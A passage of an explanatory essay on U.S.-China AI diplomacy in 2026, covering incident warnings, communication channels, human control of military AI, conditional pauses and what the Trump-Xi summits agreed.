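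A warning helps only if an attacker would be less likely to send one than a country whose break-in was an accident. Suppose half of all such break-ins are accidents, and the country responsible sends a warning in 80 percent of accidents but only 10 percent of attacks, because a warning would spoil the attack. A government that receives a warning can be about 89 percent sure the break-in was an accident. If attackers sent warnings just as often, it would be only 50 percent sure, so the sender should add evidence, such as the agents' logs.

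One objection to a communication line between rivals is that it may fail when they need it most. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends regular meetings with a narrow scope, drawing on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the American and Chinese armed forces discuss safety at sea. That precedent is mixed, because China cancelled the 2022 meetings after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies that can evaluate models and define thresholds, an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process".

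Limits on particular military uses are meant to remove the fear that a rival's machines will start or escalate a war before anyone can stop them. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. States give up little by accepting this rule, since few leaders want to hand that decision to a machine. They would give up more by accepting limits on conventional weapons, because waiting for a human to decide loses some of the speed that AI offers. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

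Such limits are also hard to check. An inspector could confirm that a targeting system has a button for human approval, but not so easily that the person pressing it reviews each target carefully. The American targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" was giving human approval too. Liao argues that without clear rules on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure may come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

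Sharing technology makes restraint more rewarding. If each country gained 1 extra point a year for as long as both held back, mutual restraint would be worth 4 instead of 3, and the threshold in the formula would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. With $\delta$ at 0.8, the agreement could then survive even if detection took six years instead of three. At 2 extra points, cheating would bring no gain. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to get them in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology.

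However, shared technology may help a rival in the race. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974 in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Letting a rival use a medical AI model over the internet would be safer than handing over the model, because the owner could cut off access if the rival cheated. But a reward works only if the rival wants it, and the rival may not want to depend on access that the owner can cut off. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders for the H200 chips it was allowed to buy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

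The strongest form of restraint is a conditional pause, in which each country stops a defined activity, such as training runs above a certain size, for as long as inspectors confirm that the other has stopped too. This directly addresses the fear of falling behind, and either country can start again if the other cheats. But a pause makes secret racing more tempting, since a country that cheated would have no competition. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 5, inspectors would have to detect secret racing within one year.

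A pause also keeps the leader ahead, and Beijing already suspects that calls for a slowdown, such as Dario Amodei's, are meant to keep China behind. Judging by the Washington treaty, the leader could offer its rival something in exchange for accepting second place, perhaps chips for civilian use or a say in which activities to stop. Such an offer would be hard to get approved in Washington, where officials tightened the chip rules three days before the two presidents met in November.

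### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China held their first official AI dialogue in May 2024, but it produced no major substantive agreement, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, finds it remarkable that they then went more than two years without another. Xiao argues that the two countries should pursue practical cooperation on safety while they compete.

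Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. In Beijing in May, they agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Domino Theory reported that both countries signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies at a G20 ministers' meeting before the two leaders met again. The summits in Washington in September and Shenzhen in November produced more specific commitments, though the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

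| Commitment | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A channel for AI incidents | Texts that both governments published in September | What counts as an incident, and who answers |
| A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | The same texts | Whether the talks have to lead to anything |
| More cooperation on AI | China's account of the November meeting | What the cooperation includes |
| Human involvement in major military action | Bessent's television interview on 20 November | Which decisions it covers, and how anyone would check |

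The U.S. and Chinese texts from September, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. In each, the two countries agree to set up a "bilateral communication channel", but the channel is for "SI incidents" in the White House text and "AI incidents" in the Chinese State Council's. SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use that term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". The difference is mostly harmless, but officials using the channel would need to know whether a misbehaving chatbot counts as an incident.

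The AI safety channel is still the most useful result of the year. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which would matter if an AI incident involved a ship or a drone. Both measures make a race less dangerous, but neither slows AI development, lets one country check what the other is building, or changes the incentive to race.

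The November understanding on military AI could matter more, but far less is known about it. Bessent told CNBC Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He also said AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" and that no major operation should begin without a human involved.

The first rule would require a human in the decision to fire at a single truck, while the last would let a general approve a campaign once and have software choose the next 2,000 targets. Bessent's wording also requires only that a human be involved, not that a human decide.

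No written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA, the US government's broadcaster. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how it would work. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's account of the meeting mentions more cooperation on AI. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asks both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. His words are compatible with Bessent's claim, but they don't confirm a rule about military operations.

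Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". He wanted American laboratories to keep their lead, which he saw as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. So both countries can honour the agreement and still race as fast as before to build the systems that a human will supervise.

### Two governments that won't slow down

Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" but said that AI had "some bad elements" and that people had to be careful with it. He told reporters that he and Xi agreed guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).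 He seems willing to accept a few shared precautions as long as no international body can enforce them.

Xi speaks more warmly about international cooperation but has not offered to slow down either. For both leaders, then, safety means keeping control of AI while developing it quickly. That leaves room for incident warnings and perhaps limits on a few military uses, but very little for a pause, which would need inspectors inside data centres in both countries.

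In an AFP report that The Straits Times published before the Shenzhen summit, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks. If Chan is right, talks could become harder as China catches up. Chan also thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen supports his caution. It promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply. If these governments can't agree to negotiate over nuclear weapons, which they have known how to count for decades, they are unlikely to negotiate over AI software first.

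As a modest next step, the two countries could compare how they test models before release. Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices on this. Such an exchange needs no inspectors and reveals few secrets if officials discuss methods instead of results. It could also give both governments the experts and shared definitions that an incident channel needs.

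Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December, which had not begun as of 5 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). On 4 December he said that Putin was unlikely to come, according to *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026). Trump and Xi will have more urgent business than AI, because their trade truce runs out on 10 January, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).
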